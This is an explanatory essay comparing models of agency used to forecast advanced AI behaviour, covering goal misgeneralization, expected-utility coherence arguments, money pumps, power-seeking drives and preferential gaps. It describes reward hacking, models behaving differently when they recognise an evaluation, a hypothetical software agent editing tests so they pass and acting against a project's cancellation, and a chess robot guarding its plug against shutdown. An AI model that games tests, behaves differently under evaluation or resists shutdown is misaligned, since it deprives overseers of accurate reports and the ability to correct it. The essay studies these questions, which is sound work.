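# Competing models of agency for predicting advanced AI behaviour

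## What the accounts try to predict

An account of agency is a general model of how an agent comes to have goals and act on them. An agent, in the loose sense that most researchers share, is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and steers events toward some outcome. People, cats, and AI systems that write software or run other programs on a user's behalf all fit this description. Researchers rely on different accounts to forecast what more advanced systems will do, so their forecasts differ.

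Forecasters need such a model because the behaviour that matters most comes after training and pre-release testing, in situations the system has never encountered. Nobody can safely stage some of those situations, such as giving a system real control of a country's electricity grid. Tests are also less informative when a system recognises them. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that some models can tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour to match, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. CADE's summary of the same report, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, states that evaluations before deployment do not always predict real-world behaviour.

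### How training works

Most of these systems are language models, which are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word or word-fragment across a huge amount of mostly human text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a simple program that checks answers. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that RL can help language-model agents pursue goals over longer stretches of time. Training produces a policy, the learned rule that turns what the model observes into what it does. No one writes this rule down or can simply read it off the model's numbers.

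Scores are an imperfect guide to what designers want. A model meant to give correct answers may learn to give answers that merely convince the grader. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. A model may also come to base its behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Experimenters have begun to measure this tendency, called reward-seeking.

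Even when the scoring is perfect, problems can arise from distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model trained on and those it now encounters. Training shapes behaviour only in the situations that occur during training, and a policy that does well there may do almost anything elsewhere.

### The coin-running agent

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used RL to train an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The coin gave a reward of 10 and was the only source of reward. The agent became good at the game, but when the researchers put the coin in random places, it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. It still cleared the obstacles,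 so its skill had survived the distribution shift, but it was not using that skill to get coins.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from reward hacking, in which an agent scores well. The coin runner scored badly, even though its reward was exactly what its designers intended. Later work shows that the coin mattered little. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the gap may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

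Could a more careful observer have seen this coming from the training runs alone? A little probability theory says no. Write $\tau$ for the agent's observed behaviour, $R$ for a goal it might be pursuing, and $\eta(R)$ for the probability an observer gives that goal before watching. Langosco and colleagues express the inference from behaviour to goal with Bayes' rule:

$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R).$$

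On the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same behaviour, so $p(\tau \mid R)$ is the same for both and cancels when one compares them:

$$\frac{\eta(\text{coin} \mid \tau)}{\eta(\text{right} \mid \tau)} = \frac{\eta(\text{coin})}{\eta(\text{right})}.$$

Even a million more levels of the same sort would not change the odds between the possible goals. The observer needs outside knowledge about which goals this kind of training tends to produce, and an account of agency is meant to supply it. Langosco and colleagues offer a small part of that knowledge. They expect training to favour stand-in goals that are easier to learn than the intended one because they depend on simpler features or are rewarded more often.

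Designers can also resolve the ambiguity by varying the training levels. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of them greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and reported that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough to make the agent seek coins anywhere. This remedy works for ambiguities that somebody has noticed. Designers can reasonably hope to notice them in a video game with one coin, but much less so in a system that learned from a large share of everything people have written.

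### The intentional stance

When we say that the coin runner "wants" to go right, we are talking about software as we would about a person. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of talking this way. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its maker built it to do, as we do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its position, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act accordingly. For example, an opponent who knows nothing about a chess computer's program can predict that it won't capture a knight if doing so would lose a rook.

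On Dennett's view, anyone may adopt the intentional stance toward anything, but how well it then works is an objective matter. He uses the example of a lectern to address the worry that this makes everything an agent. The lectern could be said to believe that it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want above all to stay there. This description adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and computers, the stance often yields predictions that no other practical method can.

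Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the idea into a calculation. Their observer holds two families of descriptions. A "device" description maps inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" description names a goal and assumes roughly competent pursuit of it. If the observer starts with even odds between the families, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

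where $M_g$ and $M_d$ are the probabilities that the agent family and the device family give to the behaviour. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" leaves the shape of its path unexplained. A thermostat sits on the edge. The move-choosing network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, strongly invites the agent description: its mechanics fill a long list of numbers, and "it wants to win at Go" fits in a line.

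Langosco and colleagues used this method to distinguish an agent pursuing the wrong goal from a broken one. In a simple grid world, the method gave a policy that reliably headed for the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. It gave a probability of about 0.07 to a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started from another square.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) treat beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets an observer guess the third. With an animal, an observer can largely assume the desires (food, safety, mates) and infer the beliefs from what the animal does. This is harder with a language model because both its beliefs and its desires are uncertain, and its apparent beliefs shift with the wording of a prompt. In pure conversation, there is also no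 clear action to compare with the model's words. Software agents give an observer more evidence because they edit files and run programs.

### Whether agency is a natural kind

A natural kind is a category that reflects divisions in the world itself, like "gold" but unlike "weed". Arguments about advanced AI often assume, perhaps wrongly, that agency is a natural kind, so that a system either is an agent or is not, and anything true of agents in general is true of every system that is one.

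Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, start from a standard definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before judging any of the four. Goals are the clearest case. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can look as if its goal is 20 degrees, and a goal of zero reward everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) likewise questions whether one can in principle separate agents from non-agents.

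Scientists in different fields do seem to model the same system differently. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, gives the example of a slime mould, a brainless single-celled organism that finds the shortest path through a maze to food. A control theorist models it as coupled feedback loops. A developmental biologist sees many competent regions coordinating, and a cognitive scientist would probably deny that it is an agent, since it has no working memory or representation of a goal. These descriptions use different mathematics and make different predictions, for instance about how the organism copes with a new kind of disturbance. The biologist's model predicts adaptive responses that go beyond simple feedback, while in the control theorist's model performance depends only on the settings of the feedback loops. Hallgren concludes that each description captures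 something and that different predictions hold in different settings.

The papers also disagree about what predictive success proves. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) counts the usefulness of describing a system as an agent as good evidence that it is one, but allows that inconsistent answers to different prompts would count against this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) regards treating a model as if it had intentions as a practical strategy that shows nothing about whether it has them. A forecaster can leave this question open, because both papers accept that such descriptions may predict well.

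The doubt about natural kinds is harder to set aside. If "agent" covers several sorts of thing, a theorem about one sort may not apply to the next AI system, however capable that system is. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* sensibly suggests that describing behaviour in terms of goals is justified where doing so unites behaviours that no single mechanical explanation unites. A hungry animal, for example, seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues, and physiology alone would probably reveal nothing that those ways have in common. Researchers have to check each AI system for this kind of unity, and the answer could change during training.

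### What an account has to supply

A description that fits past behaviour gives no reason, by itself, to expect the fit to last. A commenter named Rohin made this point in the discussion of *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online essay that applies Dennett's intentional stance to AI safety. People fear that AI will behave in new ways, and might even cause human extinction, but no one has observed such behaviour yet. Rohin argued that expecting the stance to predict it well requires something more, such as knowledge of how the system works inside, measured trends, or an analysis of which solutions training favours. Someone replied that one can demand that an intentional description hold up in new cases, but conceded that building such a description involves making assumptions about the system's workings, so the two positions are close. The essay calls a mechanistic understanding the best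 guide to behaviour on new inputs.

A useful account must identify a mechanism, either in training or in the system itself, that produces the goals it describes. It must also use that mechanism to forecast behaviour in new cases, which requires specifying the goals, because "the system will pursue its goals" forecasts nothing by itself. Finally, it must be possible for evidence to show that the account is wrong.

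The coin runner shows how a prediction can be wrong. It may have learned to run right or to run to the wall at the end of the level, and on ordinary levels both would look the same. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or turned back, but the coin runner reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so two parts of the same system had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

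Six accounts compete to make forecasts of this kind for advanced AI.

- On the coherence account, advanced agents come to have consistent preferences and act as though they maximise the expected value of a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes.
- On the equilibrium account, an agent's goals are a settlement among its parts, stable so long as no part can improve on it by its own move or objection.
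- The control-loop account treats an agent as a system of feedback loops, each of which works to restore some quantity to a set point, as a thermostat does with temperature.
- The selection account holds that the goals which survive training are those that lead to behaviour which training then reinforces.
- According to shard theory, a model's values are many separate learned influences on its decisions (shards), each active in certain contexts.
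- On the interpolation account, a model handles a new case by combining patterns it learned from similar cases in training.

More than one of these could be right, for different systems or at different stages of training.

### A test case

The six accounts can be compared by asking what each predicts in the same case. Suppose a company's code is failing its test suite, a set of small programs that check whether each part of the code does what it should. The company tells a software agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run programs, to make the suite pass by evening. The agent can repair the code, or it can edit the tests so that they pass whatever the code does. Nothing prevents it from changing the test files. Partway through, it learns that the company may cancel the project before the work is finished.

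Smith and colleagues list changing tests so that they pass "spuriously" among the behaviours that RL may accidentally encourage. They suspect that a learned reflex usually explains such behaviour better than a plan to deceive, and they illustrate how one might check with the example of a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe something, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, a learned reflex becomes more likely.

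An account should therefore predict more than whether the software agent edits the tests. It should also predict whether the agent would choose differently if it believed that someone would read its changes, or that the company would rerun the original tests afterwards. Finally, it should predict whether the agent responds to the possible cancellation by hurrying, objecting, trying to keep the project alive, or carrying on as if it had never seen the news.

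## Coherence: advanced agents as maximisers of expected utility

The coherence account uses a claim about consistent choice to predict that advanced agents will gather resources and resist shutdown. Its best-known advocates, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, combine a theorem from the 1940s with an argument that agents with inconsistent preferences can lose money. The mathematics supports the prediction less than it first appears to.

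### The axioms and the theorem

John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, asked when a single scale of numbers can describe someone's choices between gambles. They called a gamble a lottery: a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Write $X \succeq Y$ when an agent likes lottery $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $X \succ Y$ when it strictly prefers $X$. Write $pX + (1-p)Z$ for the lottery that yields $X$ with probability $p$ and $Z$ otherwise. The four axioms are:

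- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, so $X \succeq Y$ or $Y \succeq X$ (or both, which means indifference).
- Transitivity: if $X \succeq Y$ and $Y \succeq Z$, then $X \succeq Z$.
- Independence: if $X \succ Y$, then $pX + (1-p)Z \succ pY + (1-p)Z$ for any $Z$ and any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides does not reverse a preference.
- Continuity: if $X \succ Y \succ Z$, then some mixture of $X$ and $Z$ is better than $Y$ and some other mixture is worse. Nothing is so good or so bad that an arbitrarily small chance of it outweighs everything else.

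Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that

$$X \succeq Y \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that $X$ and $Y$ give to outcome $x_i$. To find the numbers, give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For anything in between, look for the chance of the best outcome (with the worst as the alternative) that the agent would accept as an even swap. Suppose that a software agent ranks "finished today" highest and "never finished" lowest, and is indifferent between "finished tomorrow" and a 70% chance of "finished today". Then "finished tomorrow" has a utility of 0.7, and the agent will prefer it to any gamble that offers only a 60% chance of finishing today and otherwise no finish at all.

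The values 0 and 1 are arbitrary, since multiplying every utility by a positive number or adding a constant does not change the agent's choices. The agent also need not represent these numbers internally, because the theorem concerns only whether an observer can describe its choices as maximising expected utility. The theorem places no limit on what the agent may value. The claim that agents incur a penalty for breaking an axiom comes from a separate argument.

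### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each time strongly enough to pay 1 dollar for the better item. It starts with A and 10 dollars. A trader offers C for A and a dollar, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers B for C and a dollar, and finally A for B and a dollar. The agent accepts both. It now has A again, but only 7 dollars. Each further round of trades costs it another 3 dollars.

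No utility function fits these preferences, because $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$ is impossible. The agent has also ended up with a dominated outcome, one that is worse than another available outcome in some respect it cares about and better in none. It could have kept A and all 10 dollars.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) sets a harder test, in which the agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free even though it knew in advance which offers were coming. The simple pump above fails this test. An agent that expects exactly three offers can reason backwards that once it has B it will pay to return to A, so accepting B means ending with A. It prefers C to A, so it stops at C, having paid one dollar for an improvement. Exploiting an agent with foresight takes a more complicated series of offers.

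*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) extends the idea from rankings to quantities. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, a loss of 3 apples, because she bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them for less. If she had traded at one consistent rate, she could not have lost fruit in this way. A consistent set of rates for everything an agent wants is most of a utility function.

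To bring in probability, Yudkowsky adapts a famous puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain 1 million dollars to a 90% chance of 5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of 5 million to a 50% chance of 1 million. With $u(0) = 0$, the first preference means that

$$u(1\text{m}) > 0.9\,u(5\text{m}),$$

while the second means that $0.45\,u(5\text{m}) > 0.5\,u(1\text{m})$, or, after doubling both sides,

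$$0.9\,u(5\text{m}) > u(1\text{m}).$$

The two cannot both hold. The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin flip that pays nothing half the time, so these people violate independence.

Yudkowsky shows how the violation can lose you money. A switch set to "1 million" or "5 million" selects a gamble, which you play only if a coin lands tails. The switch starts at "1 million". Before the flip, you are choosing between a 50% chance of 1 million and a 45% chance of 5 million. You prefer the second, so you pay a penny to move the switch to "5 million". After the coin lands tails, you are choosing between a certain 1 million and a 90% chance of 5 million. You prefer the certain million, so you pay another penny to move the switch back.

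You can also avoid this money pump by deciding on "5 million" before the flip and refusing to move the switch afterwards, which decision theorists call resolute choice. You then pay one penny for a change you wanted, but after the flip you have to act against what you now prefer. The pump therefore works only if the agent makes each choice without regard to its earlier plan. Yudkowsky himself calls these demonstrations intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and says the real argument is the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald.

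### From avoiding losses to seeking power

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, took the reasoning all the way to a forecast about machines. Combined with Yudkowsky's version, the argument goes:

1. An agent whose choices do not maximise expected utility for any utility function will, in some situation, accept a dominated outcome.
2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not accept dominated outcomes.
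3. So their choices will maximise the expected value of some utility function.
4. That function will be about what happens in the world.
5. For most functions of this kind, an agent can achieve more if it keeps running, keeps its current goals and controls more resources.
6. So advanced agents will pursue these instrumental goals unless somebody prevents it.

Omohundro called the resulting tendencies "drives" and expected advanced systems of any design to have them unless designers explicitly counteract them. His list also includes modelling one's own workings and improving oneself. He expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals and write them down as utility functions, so in his account agents partly make themselves coherent.

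His best-known illustration is a robot that values only winning chess games against good players. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's own website, explains why "we can always unplug it" gives little comfort. An unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot has a reason to prevent the unplugging. Some invented numbers show how this works. Let the robot expect $N$ more wins if it keeps running, let $q$ be the chance that someone unplugs it first, and let guarding the plug cost it $c$ wins in lost playing time. Guarding is worthwhile if

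$$N - c > (1-q)N, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad c < qN.$$

Suppose a robot maximises its expected number of chess wins. If it has 1,000 wins ahead and a 10% chance of being unplugged before it gets them, it will give up almost 100 wins to avoid being unplugged. It doesn't need to fear death or dislike people to do this. It would protect its goal for the same reason, because it would win fewer chess games if someone reprogrammed it to care about draughts.

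Actual chess programs have played better than any human for decades, and none of them tries to stop people from unplugging it. They evaluate only board positions, and they can act only by making chess moves. Omohundro's robot differs because it has a model of the world that includes its plug, and it has some means of protecting that plug. Software agents that can read company email and run programs are closer to the robot in this respect than chess programs are.

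Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He supports the premise about dominated outcomes with the weaker claim that an agent much more capable than us will have removed any flaw we could spot, so it will look coherent to us even if it is not. This claim is more plausible, but it is about what an observer can notice, and it applies only to agents far more capable than we are. An agent about as capable as its users could keep making mistakes that they can see.

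### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, attacked the move from having a utility function to having dangerous goals. As Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs his objection, it starts from the fact that every possible behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. Take any policy $\pi$ and let $h$ be a complete history of the world, including everything the agent does in it. Define

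$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ would choose at that point,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ is certain to get a utility of 1, and no agent can get more. This construction doesn't depend on any facts about $\pi$, so it works for a robot that twitches on the floor, a software agent that repairs the code, and one that edits the tests. If all of them maximise expected utility, knowing that a system does so gives us no evidence about whether it will seek power.

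The money pump argument also loses its force if an agent can have preferences about whole histories. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up back at the start with less money, but the airline has not exploited them, because they wanted the trip. An agent that pays 3 dollars to go from A back to A might likewise want the round trip.

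Shah's construction is correct, but like the desires that Dennett playfully ascribed to a lectern, it is useless for prediction, because one can write down $U$ only after finding out what the agent does. The four axioms do not help a forecaster choose a utility function beforehand.

### Grace's reply

Grace accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour but argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely. She also argues that coherence depends on an agent's actual preferences and beliefs, so an agent can be incoherent even if an observer can make sense of its actions. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second to drive off eventually because that couple has a conflict to resolve.

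In her machine example, an assistant signs its user up for a gym at 5 dollars a week, upgrades to a 7-dollar membership with morning classes, and then accepts a dollar off in return for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars and cannot attend the classes. If the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and to have money, but weighs these differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason by its own standards to change, though somebody could instead say that it wanted exactly this sequence.

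Grace thinks pressure towards coherence can work through the agent, which reforms itself, through its makers or the training process, which favour less wasteful versions, or through competition with more coherent agents. She guesses that reform usually leaves an agent close to where it began. An agent that would trade somewhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. It pursues roughly its old aims more effectively because it no longer works against itself. An AI that starts out caring inconsistently about money or clicks would become better at getting them.

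This is a good answer to anyone who takes Shah to have shown that coherence is irrelevant, but, as Grace acknowledges, it does not establish how strong the pressure towards coherence is. People still make Allais's inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, though she adds that this is weak evidence about machines, because computers have quickly managed things that took humans that long. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, gives four conditions for an agent to make itself coherent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be big enough to matter, the prospect of loss must motivate the agent to become coherent, and it must be able to change its own preferences.

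A language model in ordinary use often fails on the last of these, since its developers fix its weights before release. It can write notes to itself or adopt a rule for the current task, but it depends on its developers for lasting changes. They will remove inconsistencies that cause problems for them or their customers, but may never notice the others.

### Preferences about outcomes

Grace's argument applies to agents that already want something. The forecast about power also requires that they want the future to turn out one way rather than another. The software agent with the failing test suite shows why this matters. Suppose first that it wants the suite to pass by evening and cares about nothing else. It will edit the tests if that is the surest way to make the suite pass. It will also try to stop the project from being cancelled before then, if trying takes little effort.

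Suppose instead that it has a preference about its own actions, so that at each step it would rather leave the test files alone, whatever happens as a result. This agent may be perfectly coherent. No trader can exploit it, and if it cannot repair the code it will report failure. An agent that wants as few edited tests as possible in the world would edit one file today to stop a colleague from editing ten tomorrow. Unlike the first agent, it would also have a reason to keep itself running, so that it could go on preventing edits.

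Both agents satisfy the axioms, so the axioms don't determine which one a company will get. Someone who expects the dangerous kind needs a further reason, and there are plausible ones. People want AI systems to bring about results. When reinforcement learning scores only the final result of a long task, it favours policies that steer towards that result and penalises going in circles. This supports the forecast fairly well, and much of the coherence account's force comes from it. But it is a claim about customers and graders that no theorem establishes, and the outcome could differ if graders also scored the steps along the way.

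### Incomplete preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) disputes the argument's first premise by examining the theorems that writers on AI safety cite for it. None of them states that an agent must maximise expected utility or else be liable to accept dominated outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention dominated outcomes. The Dutch book theorems do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Wald's complete class theorem seems to support the premise, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

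Thornley challenges completeness, the common assumption that an agent either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. An agent may instead have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, where it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. Adding a small bonus to one option can distinguish a gap from indifference. If you are indifferent between two envelopes that each contain 10 dollars, you will prefer whichever one gains an extra dollar. But if you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may well leave you still without one, which would mean you were not indifferent between them.

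Let A be the egg, B the album, and A⁻ the egg minus a dollar. The agent strictly prefers A to A⁻ but has a gap between A and B, and another between B and A⁻. It starts with A. A trader offers B for A, and the agent may accept because it doesn't prefer A to B. The trader then offers A⁻ for B, and the agent may accept for the same reason. If it makes both trades, it ends up with A⁻, a dominated outcome, because it could have kept A.

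However, the agent did not have to take both trades. Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. When the trader offers A⁻, the agent remembers that it gave up A, which is strictly better, and keeps B. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it never preferred A⁻ to B. It can therefore act consistently across the trades without ranking the egg against the album.

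The rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent looks ahead and knows in advance what it will be offered. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C, and the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. This conflicts with the agent's preferences only if C is worse than B. But strict preference is transitive, so C would then be worse than A too, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A. Thornley's proof assumes this foresight and knowledge of the offers, which is fair, because a loss caused by ignorance doesn't show that anything is wrong with the agent's preferences.

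The AI safety researcher John Wentworth had suggested a simpler rule, which is to trade only for something you strictly prefer. This rule prevents the loss above but allows another. Suppose the trader offers to swap B for the agent's A and, if the agent accepts, then offers to swap A⁺ for B, where A⁺ is the egg plus a dollar. Wentworth's agent refuses the first trade and keeps A, when it could have had A⁺. Read literally, Thornley's rule also allows the agent to keep A, since it has not yet turned anything down. To be sure of avoiding this loss, the agent should also compare complete plans before it begins and discard any plan that is worse than another.

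### Replies to Thornley

Gustafsson argues for completeness without assuming that the agent is careless. The argument assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get, not on what it could have had earlier. On that assumption, giving up B for A⁻ cannot be irrational, because A is no longer available. Gustafsson can then build a sequence of choices in which an agent with gaps in its preferences has to accept a loss. Thornley points out that this conclusion is about what rationality requires, while a forecaster wants to know what machines will do. A machine with a memory can take account of the options it turned down, and has good reason to do so.

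In the discussion of Thornley's essay, Charlie Steiner objected that an agent with preferential gaps and a memory will come to look as if its preferences were complete. Once it has chosen the album over the egg and sticks to that choice, an observer could fit a utility function to its behaviour. A commenter named Lucius argued that decision theory is only about outward behaviour, so an agent that behaves as though it has complete preferences has them. Thornley replied that nobody gets predictions from outward behaviour alone. If an agent pays to go from vanilla to strawberry to chocolate and back to vanilla, whether we should expect it to stop depends on whether it cares about flavours or about sequences of trades. Once we have said what it cares about, we can observe a gap from outside by adding a dollar to one option and seeing that the agent's choices don't change.

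Steiner's point has some force for agents that run for a long time, but the fitted utility function will still depend on the order in which the offers arrived. Two copies of the same agent could end up looking like maximisers of different functions, and no one could have predicted which function would fit which copy. This is a serious defect in an account meant to predict behaviour.

Another commenter found a flaw in the rule itself. Suppose an agent turns down 100 dollars for a lottery ticket, and the ticket loses. Someone now offers it 99 dollars. Under the rule, the agent must refuse because 99 dollars is worse than the 100 it turned down, which is absurd. Thornley accepted the point and restricted the rule to cases in which no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

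Several critics thought that the essay attacked a position nobody holds, since the authors it cites know that theorems have assumptions. Much of that dispute is about what counts as a "coherence theorem". A review of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes a related complaint, that people wrongly treat von Neumann and Morgenstern's result as the main coherence theorem. The mathematics is largely settled. All the theorems that end in a single utility function for the agent assume completeness or something equivalent. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so they are undermined too if it fails.

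The important disagreement is whether powerful agents will have gaps in their preferences. One commenter expected an advanced agent with a lot at stake to think until it had decided whether the egg or the album was worth more, since thinking takes little effort. Others replied that ranking everything takes a lot of effort, that an AI which learned its values from people may have learned their gaps too, and that designers might train a system to fall back on a default action in unfamiliar situations. Neither side has a decisive argument. Nothing prevents an agent from filling its gaps, but if Thornley is right, it will not lose anything by leaving them open. The risk of exploitation, which was supposed to push agents towards a utility function, would then give it no reason to fill them.

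An agent with gaps in its preferences can still be capable and organised. One way to model it is as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function, and the equilibrium account starts from this model. Such an agent may also be safer. If the software agent has a gap between finishing the project and the company cancelling it, a slightly better chance of finishing need not give it a reason to interfere. Thornley has since proposed giving AI systems such gaps so that they do not resist shutdown.

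### Useful power and sought power

Almost any advanced agent that maximises a utility function over outcomes would do better with more money, computing power and time. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes this claim, that power would be useful for many goals, from the claim that agents with those goals will seek it. Most people would find it useful to own a bank, but very few try to get one. Seeking power takes time, may fail and may provoke opposition, and there is often an easier way to get what one wants.

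The chess robot illustrates this, because it guards its plug only while $c < qN$. If it expects to play just 20 more games, or if nobody is likely to unplug it, even a modest effort to guard the plug is wasted. An agent that has to make one test suite pass by evening is in a similar position. More servers would help a little, but acquiring them would probably take until midnight, after the deadline.

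Gallow used decision theory to ask which choices an agent would tend to make if its ultimate desires were picked at random. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that leave more options open later. He did not find a bias towards the other standard instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe.

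Random desires are an imperfect model of an AI system, since companies train agents for particular kinds of work. The aims this work gives agents could make them more or less likely to seek power than random desires would. An agent trained on short tasks that end cleanly would have little use for power, while one instructed to maximise a company's profits over ten years would have a use for resources from the first day. The forecast of power-seeking is therefore strongest for agents with long-term, open-ended aims and easy opportunities to gain control, and quite weak for agents whose tasks end within a day.

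### What would count against the account

To test the expected-utility account fairly, a tester writes a short description of what the agent is supposed to want, then checks whether it predicts the agent's choices in situations that weren't used to choose the description. If the tester has to redefine the outcomes after each surprise, the account has failed for that agent.

The clearest evidence against it would be a highly capable agent that has preferential gaps and still avoids dominated outcomes. An experimenter could offer the agent two important options, improve one slightly, check whether it still shows no preference, and then put it through sequences of trades like the ones above. If the gaps persisted and the agent took no losses, this would show that an agent can be competent and impossible to exploit without maximising expected utility.

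Evidence that greater capability does not bring greater consistency would also count against the account. If more capable models still reversed their choices when someone reworded a question, even after they had seen the contradiction and could correct it, the pressure Grace describes would be too weak to base forecasts on. Researchers have begun to measure the preferences of language models, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models fail by pursuing wrong goals or by acting inconsistently.

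The software agent allows a more direct test. If it edits the tests because it wants the company to accept its work, it should stop once it believes the company will rerun the original tests, because editing would no longer help. If it believes this and edits them anyway, it is not maximising that goal. The news that the project may be cancelled allows a similar test. Researchers could give the agent an easy, permitted way to keep the project alive, such as asking the manager for another day, and make sure it understands what the request would achieve. An agent that wants the project finished should ask. If agents that otherwise seem to want this regularly don't ask, then wanting an outcome does not reliably lead agents to protect the means to it, even when doing so takes almost no effort.

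## Equilibrium: an agent's goals as a settlement among its parts

On the equilibrium account, an agent's goals are a settlement among its parts, and gaps in its preferences can reflect disagreements among those parts. A "part" can be anything inside the agent that the intentional stance describes well, such as a person's wish to eat less or a learned tendency in a neural network.

### A committee with vetoes

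Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, imagines an agent choosing pizza. It prefers pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and both toppings together to either alone. Between pepperoni and mushroom, it keeps whichever it already has. Wentworth models this agent as a committee of two that must agree on any change. One member gives a pizza 1 point for pepperoni, and the other gives it 1 point for mushroom. The committee prefers $Y$ to $X$ when

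$$u_i(Y) \ge u_i(X) \text{ for every member } i, \text{ and } u_j(Y) > u_j(X) \text{ for at least one member } j.$$

Pepperoni scores (1,0) and mushroom (0,1), so swapping either for the other lowers one member's score by a point, and that member vetoes the swap. No trader can pump money out of this committee. Every trade it accepts raises at least one member's score and lowers no one's, so no series of trades can bring it back to where it started with less money.

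Wentworth argues that a large enough committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. Financial markets are the main real-world example. They are very hard to exploit, yet in general no single utility function describes a market's behaviour. A market's response to an offer depends on how wealth is spread among its traders, which depends on earlier trades. The traders will never agree to redistribute their wealth for its own sake, so the market has no preference between distributions. Wentworth suspects that people work in a similar way.

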